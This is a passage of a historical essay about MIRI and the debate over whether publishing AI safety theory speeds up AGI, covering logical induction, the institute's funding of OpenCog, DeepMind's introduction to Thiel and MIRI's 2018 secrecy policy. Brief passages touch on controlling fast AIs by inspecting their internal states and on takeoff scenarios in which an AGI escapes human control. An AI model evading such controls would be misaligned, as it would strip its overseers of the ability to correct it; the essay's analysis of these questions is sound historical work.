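MIRI's staff disagreed about this. In the 2013 thread, Shulman wrote that humanity was probably not doomed by AI, though the risk was significant, and that Paul Christiano would say the same. He cited surveys of AI experts and of attendees at a machine intelligence conference, in which the median estimates put good outcomes as more likely than an existential catastrophe. These estimates do not measure *g* exactly, because respondents may have assumed that somebody would do safety research. Still, anyone who believed them would accept Soares's trade only if *w*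 were larger than *k*.

Shulman also gave a reason for optimism that bears on *T*. He argued that if ten to fifty people could solve AI safety and build AGI in under fifty years, then a few hundred AIs that were not much cleverer than people but ran 1,200 times faster could do it in under a month. People would have to control these AIs while they worked, which they could do by testing copies, reading the AIs' internal states and giving them small tasks. On this view, the theory can be finished slightly after AGI if AGI's makers can hold back for a month, so a decade of early theory work adds little.

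Dai replied that such AIs would probably be better at improving AI than at the philosophy that Friendliness required. He also thought that doing fifty years of work in a month would leave people almost no time to check it. One of Shulman's examples of a suitable task was finding a machine-checkable proof of a lemma. AI systems now do this well, which supports the technical half of Shulman's argument but doesn't address Dai's point about philosophy.

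The value of *k* is also doubtful. The second of Soares's two routes needs time for governments to reach agreements, for scientists to learn to copy brains or, on Dai's list, for people to become more intelligent. Losing ten of twenty years would hurt all of these. Research that kept the first route open but shortened timelines therefore made the second less likely to succeed, so Soares could not support both equally.

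Even the futures that would be lost with or without the research would be lost ten years sooner. This matters a great deal to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, but little to someone who cares mainly about the billions of years in which humanity might flourish.

Soares's example also assumes that builders adopt the foundations. This limits the risk somewhat, since a theory can hardly speed up AGI by ten years if nobody uses it. But builders could use a theory of logical uncertainty to improve a system's reasoning and still give it a bad goal. Today's neural networks, which their developers only partly understand, are closer to the system built through years of hacks in Soares's example than to the one built on a decade of foundational work.

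### A stock market in mathematical statements

Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch, Soares and two colleagues presented MIRI's theory, logical induction, in September 2016. They imagined a stock market where shares in statements are traded. A share in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the share costs 10 cents, the market's probability for the statement is 10 percent. Prices change from day to day while a slow theorem prover proves more statements.

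Each trader is a program that uses the day's prices to decide how much of each share to buy or sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every combination of true and false statements that the theorems so far leave open. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter conference version of the work, says that a market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means roughly that the time the trader needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

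This one requirement has many consequences, all proved by showing that if the prices had a certain flaw, some simple trader could make unlimited money from it. Suppose the price of a share swings for ever between 40 and 60 cents. A trader that buys one share at 40 and sells it at 60 gains 20 cents on every swing and never risks more than 40, so it exploits the market. A market that meets the criterion must therefore settle on a price for every statement.

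Or suppose that a statement costs 30 cents and its negation 50. Exactly one of them is true, so a trader can buy both for 80 cents and be sure of a dollar, without knowing what the statement means. Such traders make the prices of related statements consistent, often before the theorem prover has proved or disproved either one.

Statements about their own prices need more care. The statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" is true at 49 cents, so traders want to buy, and false at 50, so they want to sell. If they switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some set of prices is stable.

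They also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion:

- One part lists every efficient trader, caps what each can lose, and merges them into a single large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. If any trader could exploit the market, the merged one could too.
- Another part looks at what the merged trader is about to do on day *n* and sets prices at which it can gain at most 1/2^*n* dollars.

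The merged trader can never gain more than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which is always less than a dollar. It cannot exploit the market, so no efficient trader can.

### What it guarantees, and why nobody can run it

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had wanted from a good reasoner about mathematics, and proved that their algorithm has twelve of them, at least approximately or in the long run. The probabilities it assigns become consistent with logic. For large *n*, it gives "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" a probability of about 10 percent, if no efficient method can predict the digits. Its probability for a statement that nobody can prove or disprove never settles at 0 or 100 percent. In the limit, it also does better than Solomonoff's ideal predictor.

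The property of logical induction closest to MIRI's older worries is self-trust, meaning that the algorithm sets its current prices as if its future prices will be more reliable. In 2013, a critic of the early work on probabilities had wanted this property. The critic wrote that an AI with a module for mathematical intuition should expect the module to be more accurate after running for longer, and that this would give the AI grounds for building a more powerful version of itself. Löb's theorem prevents a system that relies only on proofs from fully trusting itself, and logical induction partly overcomes this limit by using probabilities. However, it covers trust in future beliefs and gives an AI no way to determine whether a successor will keep its goals.

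The algorithm is too slow to be practical, and Garrabrant and colleagues called its running time "abysmal". Each day it has to simulate more traders, and it finds its prices by trying one list of possible prices after another. It must test each list against every combination of true and false for the statements involved, and one extra statement can double the number of combinations.

Another obstacle is that nobody can compute in general how long the prices will take to become accurate, even with faster computers. If a program could name, for every provable statement, a day after which the statement's price would stay above any given level below a dollar, people could use it to determine whether an arbitrary statement is provable. Logicians have shown that no program can do this.

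The algorithm also cannot prioritize particular questions, so someone who wants its probability for one conjecture has to wait while it works on everything else. An AGI builder who downloaded the paper in 2016 would have got a definition and some theorems, but no usable component.

### The danger check

Anna Salamon, by then a member of MIRI's board, recalled that the institute nevertheless "tried paranoidly to make sure Logical Induction 'wasn't dangerous'" before releasing it. Nate Soares quoted her in the 2018 post that explained MIRI's decision to keep most new research private. She found the check striking because the result contained only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. She did not say who did the check, what they looked for or what would have made them hold the paper back.

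Salamon added that MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, which she considered an even more extreme example. Her remark suggests that caution may have contributed to Yudkowsky's earlier delay, though his 2009 posts give little sign of this.

Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that people would turn their theory into working programs. Solomonoff's predictor is useless in practice, but many successful machine learning programs use its basic method, which is to consult many experts, reward the accurate ones and penalise the complicated ones. Garrabrant and colleagues thought one of the main applications of logical induction would be a similar method for reasoning about logical facts. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, also pointed towards new methods of this kind.

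They also sketched an experiment that would take a limited subject and a set of very fast traders, use standard approximations such as gradient descent to find roughly stable prices, and test whether the program learns to respect logical patterns. They noted that the method was not limited to logic and would learn to predict a webcam's picture if given pixels instead of mathematical statements. All this could improve an AI whatever its goals. They argued that it would help safety because engineers could build reliable systems more easily if they could compare their shortcuts with an ideal known to behave well, much as Soares had hoped in 2015.

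A reviewer could reasonably have cleared the paper as it stood, since nobody could run the algorithm, but could not have determined what it might lead to. This was Dai's slippery slope again. Whether the next step was dangerous depended on the readers, and the paper described that step to them.

The early response came mostly from theorists. Critch presented the work to effective altruists in a talk, *Logical induction progress in AI alignment* (2016). According to MIRI's October 2016 newsletter, two blogs popular with mathematicians and computer scientists discussed the paper, and a forum for research on agent foundations carried four follow-ups. Their titles, which include *Universal Inductors* and *The Set of Logical Inductors Is Not Convex*, suggest theoretical work that was unlikely to save engineers years of effort. Critch's slides listed MIRI's next steps as improving the theory and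 using it to pose and solve new problems in alignment.

In 2018 Soares wrote that logical inductors give at least a clue to why people use words like "probably" about mathematics, but he described this as an interesting hint rather than a full answer. If so, MIRI had not yet reached the good formal understanding that he had expected to bring AGI sooner, and publishing the paper was a much smaller risk than the one he had defended to Dai.

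## OpenCog, DeepMind and acceleration through money and contacts

In 2008, Yudkowsky considered a theory of self-modifying agents too dangerous to publish, yet the Singularity Institute was paying programmers to work on an open-source AGI. Its 2010 conference gave DeepMind's founders a way to reach their first major investor. Neither project needed the institute's research, so restricting what it published could not have prevented this kind of help.

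### Paying for an open-source AGI

OpenCog was an open-source project that Ben Goertzel started with code from his company Novamente. It gave programmers a shared store of knowledge and a server on which different learning and reasoning programs could run together. It also included OpenCogPrime, a public design for a complete AGI. In March 2009 the front page of the project's wiki, *The Open Cognition Project*, listed the institute as a founding sponsor and "major contributor of funding". From January 2008 the institute paid for a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. Novamente supplied staff, and Google paid eleven students to write code that summer. Interest from the Singularity Summit helped bring thirty people to a developers' meeting in October.

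The institute was sponsoring the project, whose long-term goal, according to the wiki, was "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI", which included developing tools for AGI safety.

Goertzel also became the institute's director of research. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a short biography, described him as in charge of the direction of the institute's whole research division. But in an October 2010 essay on the website of the IEET, a futurist think tank, Goertzel wrote that he took the title while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and that he never directed any of the institute's other research.

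By the same account, the relationship faded when Tyler Emerson handed leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar. The institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and after a while Goertzel gave up his title but stayed on as an adviser. He described no quarrel and did not mention danger as a reason for the change.

The institute's support for OpenCog is hard to reconcile with its secrecy about theory. Anyone who thought OpenCog's design might work should have feared it more than any theorem, because the code was free to download and run, while those who were sure it would never work had no reason to fear it but little reason to fund it. Goertzel's account suggests that the support depended on who was running the institute at the time, and that nobody had considered Yudkowsky's worry when deciding what to fund.

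### Goertzel's reply to the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote the 2010 essay because readers influenced by the institute had left many comments on his blog saying they hoped OpenCog would fail. One told him that going ahead without being 100 percent sure of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust. The comments reflected a belief he called the "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out the human race.

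He said he had never seen a clear argument for it, so he put one together from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for people.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
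- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design would probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible. He doubted the second, because human values have changed a lot over history and seemed to him fairly robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress until then. He had no strong view on the fourth premise and thought that experiments with early systems would have to settle it.

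He also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. The proof would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on a mathematical definition of safety, which nobody had. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their thinking. People could then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world.

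Much of this has held up. Researchers have learned a lot about safety by experimenting on working systems, and AI has improved over years rather than overnight. But Goertzel admitted that he could not confidently estimate the odds of a hard takeoff, which is a weak basis for going ahead when the possible outcome is extinction. He was also more worried about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about takeoff, and an open-source project would make those AGIs available to such people along with everyone else.

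The deeper disagreement was about whether speeding up AGI is bad. In the race model, bringing AGI forward by *a* years counts only as a loss. Goertzel saw benefits in getting AGI sooner, because it might cure diseases that kill people every day and might protect humanity from other dangerous technologies. But he agreed with the institute's supporters about what followed from their premise. He wrote that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish theory about how to build AGI. By that standard, the institute should not have sponsored OpenCog.

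### How DeepMind met Peter Thiel

Shane Legg had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that the institute would probably not be first to AGI. By 2010, he was planning a company to build AGI with two partners, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience. That August, Hassabis gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco on how to build AGI by studying the brain. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the lecture was "an alibi". He wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference. The New Statesman (2025) reported that Thiel had also given Yudkowsky's institute early funding.

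"I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis told the New York Times, in an interview quoted by Business Insider. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel invited him back the next day, and Hassabis made his pitch then.

Published figures for Thiel's investment in DeepMind differ only slightly. Sebastian Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length for *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 history of DeepMind. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Thiel paid $2 million for half the company. The New York Times reported a figure of about $2.25 million. Hodson wrote that DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel, which was about $2.2 million at the exchange rates of the time.

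According to *Book Review*, a post about Mallaby's book on the blog Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. Hodson's article and Mallaby's talk don't mention Yudkowsky, but they are compatible with this account, since an introduction would have given Hassabis his chance to talk about chess. None of these accounts mentions Yudkowsky recommending the investment or helping with the technology.

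Thiel was interested in AGI without the institute's prompting. At the 2009 Summit, he said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, which worried him more than a robot uprising. A year before Hassabis came, the institute therefore knew that its most important patron wanted AGI sooner.

A second DeepMind investor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had the opposite concern. In a 2011 phone call with Holden Karnofsky, published with their later emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), he said he had first learned of the problem of Friendly AI from the institute. He put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and he wanted many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not". In a comment collected under the heading *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that he had missed the first round of investment,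 but that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. For Tallinn, investing in an AGI company could be safety work if its founders took the danger seriously.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI

Thiel's investment also brought Hassabis together with Elon Musk, because Thiel had backed them both. At the Council event, Mallaby described their conversation. Musk said that a colony on Mars would protect humanity if anything went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow Musk there. After a long silence, Musk said he wanted to do AI too.

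Musk took a small stake in DeepMind and bragged about it to Larry Page of Google, which may have prompted Google to make an offer. Musk then tried to buy DeepMind himself. Hassabis turned him down, mainly because Musk lacked the computers, and sold to Google in early 2014 for £400 million. By Mallaby's account, Musk needed a new plan, and in 2015 Sam Altman suggested what became OpenAI, a rival to Google that would share its work with everybody.

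DeepMind's own safety precautions contributed to this. Hassabis had set up an oversight board and invited Musk to join it. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, quotes his description of a board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans and then, as Hassabis saw it, used them to double-cross him.

In February 2023 Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, which TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) called an unlikely pairing. The same month he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize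 for this. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, later put it more firmly, writing that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel.

Altman was in a good position to know why he helped start OpenAI, but he did not explain how Yudkowsky had influenced the decision. He was also running a company that was trying to build AGI, and Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that AGI could kill everyone. Altman surely knew that the remark, though praise by his own standards, was an accusation by Yudkowsky's. "More than anyone else" is also an exaggeration, given how much modern AI owes to the researchers who made neural networks work.

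His first reason is the most believable. Mallaby observed that every early AI lab began with people saying they must not destroy humanity. The institute had been spreading that concern since before any of those labs existed, and people who accepted it could conclude that they should build AGI themselves before someone worse did.

Yudkowsky agreed that the founding of OpenAI had mattered greatly, but he thought it was a disaster and blamed Musk. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage, because the launch had wrecked an emerging spirit of cooperation. His criticism left out his own introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel, without which Musk might not have met Hassabis when he did. A month after Altman's tweet, Yudkowsky called in TIME for a total halt to the development of powerful AI.

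### Whether the money would have come anyway

The institute's support for OpenCog was its most direct contribution to building AGI, though it probably had the least effect on when AGI arrives. Goertzel called the support "instrumental in getting OpenCog off the ground", but he already had the code and a company, and within months he also had Google's students. After the institute withdrew, he found other backers. LittleSis' *OpenCog Foundation* names the Hong Kong government among them. OpenCog's GitHub page describes work on robots, finance and genomics, and lists the core software as active as of 2024, but no leading AI system grew out of the project.

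The evidence is mixed on whether DeepMind needed the institute's conference to get Thiel's money. Mallaby said that Hassabis had "no plan B" and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI company more than a decade before it could have a product. When Hassabis had looked for money in London for his earlier games company, one supposed venture capitalist gave him too much to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. On the other hand, Hassabis spent a year preparing for his meeting with Thiel, and would probably have found another way to get it. Thiel's wealth, his desire for AGI and his liking for chess did not depend on the conference.

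DeepMind also depended on Thiel only briefly. According to the LessWrong post, he liked the investment in 2010 partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he declined to invest more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. That year, Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto trained AlexNet, the image recognition program that set off intense competition for AI researchers. Within about a year of Thiel's decision, Google, Facebook and Musk were trying to buy DeepMind. A company started in 2013 would have had many potential investors, though DeepMind's early results, and the 5,000 percent return that Hodson says its first investors made, must have encouraged some of them.

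A rough calculation shows what matters here. Let *p* be the chance that DeepMind would have gone without funding in 2010 if there had been no Summit, *d* the number of years it would then have lost, and *f* the fraction of that delay that would have carried over to AGI. The Summit's expected effect is

*a* = *p* × *d* × *f*

If *p* is one half, *d* is three years and *f* is one fifth, then *a* is 0.3 years, or just under four months. If *p* is 90 percent and *f* is one half, with *d* unchanged, *a* is about sixteen months. These inputs are guesses, and *f* is the hardest to judge because DeepMind's largest effect on the pace of AI may have been to provoke Musk into backing a competitor.

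OpenAI's effect is even harder to estimate. Its founders wanted a rival to Google, and by 2015 neural networks worked well enough that someone else would probably have started one. But a different rival might have moved more slowly. The LessWrong post reports that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Hassabis told Mallaby at the time that this was war, and the post quotes Mallaby's conclusion that the incentives to move gradually then collapsed.

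The institute's influence was arguably good on balance, because founders who worried about safety started AGI companies ahead of people who did not. Hassabis had wanted the best researchers on one careful team, and before selling DeepMind he got Google to sign an agreement that gave an ethics board control of any future AGI. But the concern for safety that helped start these companies has been much less effective at restraining them. The Millicosm post points out that the oversight committee no longer exists and that Google has completely absorbed DeepMind.

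### Who saw it coming

Yudkowsky knew how much AGI researchers feared that a rival would finish first. This was most of what he needed to know to predict a race between companies, but he does not seem to have concluded that the institute should stop introducing these researchers to investors. The institute's supporters saw such contacts as a benefit. Tallinn valued the Summit as a place to spread the institute's ideas, and was pleased that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had urged other developers to listen to Yudkowsky.

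The nearest thing to a warning came from Dario Amodei, who was outside the institute. He joined Karnofsky's 2011 call, in which Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associate with defusing it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb". He doubted the institute's whole picture of AI and had no particular investment in mind. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser doubted that a nonprofit could do much to accelerate AGI, but he was referring to research. By then DeepMind had been spending Thiel's money for more than two years.

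## MIRI's 2018 decision to keep most research private

In 2013 MIRI was still deciding case by case which results to publish. On Thanksgiving Day 2018, Nate Soares announced that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

The words "most" and "usually" left plenty of room for exceptions. The main change was that researchers now needed a reason to publish a result, whereas before they had needed one to keep it private. This matters most for results whose consequences nobody has time to study, since those now stay private by default.

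In 2015 Soares told Wei Dai that research could be worth doing even if it was likely to bring AGI sooner. The 2018 policy let MIRI do such research while giving fewer people the chance to misuse it.

### An alternative to gradient descent

The rule applied mainly to a programme that MIRI had started the year before. MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new research directions while continuing its work on agent foundations, its mathematical agenda from 2014. The new directions came from ideas by Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a precursor to the work in about 2015. Soares described the aims of the new research in the 2018 announcement but gave no technical details.

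The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which developers train neural networks. A neural network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights. The training program measures how wrong the network's answers are, and then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

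After enough repetitions, the network does its task well. But nobody chose the individual weights, and it is hard to work out what they do. Soares feared that a powerful network trained this way might end up with goals of its own. He compared this to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but still produced people who use birth control.

MIRI wanted a method of optimisation that would be transparent from the start and apply to as wide a range of problems as gradient descent does. The method did not need to be as fast or as easy to use, and Soares did not expect it to classify pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be made very transparent, and to experiment on deeper alignment problems than people had already tried on computers. Its staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical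 logic. MIRI had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician but could now use ordinary good engineers, and Soares's announcement was partly meant to recruit such engineers.

One LessWrong reader doubted that the plan could succeed. The reader argued that any model that recognises cats will be very complicated, whatever method people use to find it, and that training a network out of simple, reusable parts might not make the result easier to understand.

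MIRI had checked the logical induction paper for danger before releasing it, but this programme gave MIRI a better reason for secrecy. Nobody could run the logical induction algorithm on a useful problem. A broadly applicable alternative to gradient descent, however, would be a general method for building AI, and people who didn't care about its transparency could use it too.

### Five reasons for secrecy

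Soares's first reason was that MIRI needed to make progress quickly. He thought AGI was likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and the speed of recent progress in machine learning alarmed many of his colleagues. Explaining results to outsiders takes time that researchers could spend finding new ones. He accepted that outreach could be valuable but thought most people working on AGI safety were already trying to influence or enlarge the field, so MIRI would do more good by working directly on the problem.

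He also thought outsiders would get little from MIRI's unfinished ideas. The purpose of the research was what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, Soares had been confused about why infinity plus eight is still infinity, but by twenty he had learned concepts that resolved the confusion, which mathematicians had worked out long before. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as "optimisation", but it had not finished. Soares compared its current work to the journals of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes. Most scientists could skip the journals and wait for the few equations in which James Clerk Maxwell later expressed those discoveries.

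The comparison to Faraday and Maxwell also supports publishing research. According to Soares, Maxwell found the right mathematical language by reading Faraday. If Faraday had kept his notes private, Maxwell would have had to work in his laboratory to read them. MIRI's rule was similarly based on the assumption that whoever could turn its notes into clear theory already worked there or would join.

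Soares also thought privacy helped researchers focus, though he considered this a smaller reason that did not justify the rule on its own. He found that researchers spend a surprising amount of effort imagining how their work will look to others, and notice this only when they enter a closed room and promise not to share the conversation. He pointed out that isolated people had often done the early work in a science, and that startup founders find it useful to work in secret.

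Soares's fourth reason was that researchers were holding back their own ideas. They knew that an insight about alignment might also help people build AGI, and because checking for this takes a lot of thought, many flinched from ideas they had not yet checked. Soares feared that these included most of the deep ones. Under the new rule, researchers could share an idea with colleagues at once and decide later whether it was safe to publish. When MIRI held closed retreats, researchers reported that they could think more freely and that their brainstorming went further. Soares relied on these impressions and did not compare what researchers produced in open and closed settings.

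One MIRI-funded researcher, whom the rule did not directly affect, said they instead dropped any line of research that seemed likely to raise the risk, and so published the vast majority of their work. Soares wanted to end this kind of self-censorship.

The last reason was spillover itself. The table below shows how much of the case for secrecy depended on it.

| Reason | Mainly about | Would it apply if the work could not speed up AGI? |
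|---|---|---|
| Haste | Productivity | Yes |
| Little use to outsiders | Productivity | Yes |
| Focus | Productivity | Yes |
| Researchers holding back ideas | Productivity | No |
| Possible spillover | AGI risk | No |

Three of the five reasons would apply to many groups doing difficult theoretical work, most of which publish anyway. The worry about speeding up AGI therefore influenced the policy more than a count of the reasons suggests. It was itself a reason for secrecy, and it also caused the inhibition that secrecy was supposed to relieve.

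### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two analogies to explain why he was unsure whether MIRI's work would speed up AGI. In the harmless case, the work would resemble interval arithmetic. Computers usually represent a quantity as a single number, which may be slightly wrong, and small errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic instead uses a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a floor is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres wide and between 2.9 and 3.1 metres long. Ordinary arithmetic might multiply 2 by 3 and give an area of 6 square metres. Interval arithmetic multiplies the lower limits together and the upper limits together, and gives an area between 5.51 and 6.51 square metres.

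The second answer is safer because it includes the possible error. But it takes more work to calculate, so the discovery of interval arithmetic could not have made anyone's programs faster. If MIRI's theory was like this, Soares wanted to spread it as widely as possible, so that the people building powerful AI would adopt it.

MIRI's theory might instead resemble probability theory. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. But it was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. Someone who wanted to prevent image classifiers would have had little reason to worry about early work on probability. Soares thought that if MIRI's theory was like this, it was much less clear that publishing would do good.

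MIRI could not tell in advance which analogy would hold, because deconfusion changes what people can think of next. An insight's most important consequences might be ideas that someone else has five or ten years later. Soares concluded that MIRI should delay releasing its work, possibly for a very long time, while it found out where each insight led. MIRI could also choose who received a result, and share it with another closed safety group before the public.

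A simple calculation shows why uncertainty favoured delay. Let *p* be the chance that a result is of the dangerous kind, *b* the benefit of publishing it if it is harmless, and *h* the harm if it is not. Publishing does more good than harm on average only when

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *h*, which means *p* < *b*/(*b* + *h*)

If the harm from publishing a result would be nine times as large as the benefit, MIRI should publish only when it is more than 90 percent sure that the result is harmless. Soares's view that outsiders had little use for the work makes the benefit small, which lowers the risk of harm that MIRI should accept. But it should also reduce the harm, at least for a while, because people who cannot use a theory to make AI safer may also be unable to use it to make AI more powerful. The case for secrecy requires that careless builders would eventually get more from the theory than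 careful ones would, or get it sooner.

### Why short timelines weaken the concern

Soares admitted that spillover matters less if AGI is close. A theoretical insight that takes ten years to affect practical AI could bring AGI forward by up to fifteen years if AGI would otherwise arrive in twenty-five, but it would come too late to have any effect if AGI would otherwise arrive in five. In the second case, *a* in the race model is zero. Soares expected that if AGI were that close, most of the value of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to systems based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

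Many people at MIRI thought short timelines were at least plausible, but they disagreed about how likely. Soares did not want a policy that would be safe only if AGI was near. His caution about spillover was sensible, but a short timeline also limits how much new foundations can improve safety. Researchers would have to finish them, and developers would have to adopt them in place of gradient descent, before anyone built AGI with existing methods. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, so the years after 2018 have looked more like the case in which Soares thought spillover mattered less.

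### The costs, and why MIRI had waited

MIRI expected the rule to be expensive. Soares listed five kinds of cost:

- MIRI would have fewer chances to work with potential recruits and judge them.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without its ideas.
- It would get less feedback from visitors and other scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
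- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

He promised to work hard on the recruiting problem. He was not very worried about slowing down other researchers, because he thought they were getting little from MIRI's work. He expected the other drawbacks of keeping research private to have their full effect.

Soares said these drawbacks were also why MIRI had not adopted the rule years earlier. MIRI had been shorter of money and more dependent on outreach before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico brought leading AI researchers into the discussion of safety. By 2018 other people were doing the outreach, and MIRI's finances had improved. Yudkowsky had worried about spillover for well over a decade, and the main change was that MIRI was now in a better position to act on that worry. Soares did not say that its research had suddenly become more dangerous.

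Funding turned out to be less of a problem than Soares had expected. By December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy, according to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). It was financially comfortable enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

### How outsiders reacted

Press coverage of the decision focused on the dangers of AI. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that MIRI was the first prominent organisation of its kind to no longer publish all its findings, and called this the most extreme reaction yet to concerns about openness. It gave the fear of aiding an unchecked superintelligence as MIRI's reason and left out the arguments about productivity. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful "if only so that it generates data" about its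 consequences.

On LessWrong, several readers found the arguments about productivity convincing. One thought secrecy was a bad way to build a field but made sense for a group that wanted only to make research progress. Another saw the same problem in biosecurity, where public discussion of how to prevent an attack can give attackers ideas. They agreed with Soares that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses has a real downside.

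Other readers described how the secrecy could hurt people outside MIRI. A student who planned to write a dissertation on AI systems that have a limited effect on the world expected to be frustrated if the work only repeated what MIRI already knew. Another reader was concerned that people who might join MIRI in five years needed something to learn from, and thought the most dedicated would gladly read rough notes if MIRI had no time to write papers. A third wanted several independent safety teams because one team can miss a fatal flaw that another would notice, which works only if the teams can see each other's ideas.

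People also disagreed about how strict the rule was. Soares said that nobody would share ideas from closed retreats outside, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". But someone familiar with the policy wrote on LessWrong that a research programme should be made public without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. In their view, the policy was there to help researchers who felt uneasy about publishing.

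### Secrets between colleagues

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described stricter secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Taylor left before Soares announced the rule, so she was describing MIRI as the new programme was starting.

According to Taylor, many of her colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because answering might force someone to reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when people would develop advanced AI. The post would have contained no technical results,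 but someone discouraged her from writing it on the grounds that a serious public discussion of the question would make AI arrive sooner.

Taylor thought shorter timelines had prompted the secrecy. In early 2017 MIRI's leaders came to expect AGI sooner, but by Soares's later argument this should have made them less worried about spillover from theory. A former colleague who had worked at MIRI for almost exactly the same period as Taylor agreed that it had become more secretive, but thought the main reason was the race between DeepMind and OpenAI, in which someone would use any new advance immediately. This explanation fits better, because an idea that companies can use within months can do harm even when AGI is close.

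The colleague did not remember any rule against knowing, at least in outline, what other people were doing. Soares replied that Taylor was honestly reporting what she remembered, and that the colleague's comment more or less matched his own memory. He felt that she had misunderstood him in some conversations. His example concerned a plan for using AGI safely, and he did not discuss the alleged rule against asking questions. It is therefore unclear whether this was a general rule or something Taylor heard in a particular setting.

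Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate whom MIRI paid but did not employ, found the alleged rule the most troubling part of Taylor's account. She could accept that only some employees knew certain secrets, but considered it very extreme to treat even the existence of a project as too dangerous to mention. She thought MIRI was overconfident that it could choose the right direction without outside criticism. Technical secrecy worried her less than secrecy about management and general plans, which she believed MIRI's supporters needed to know about.

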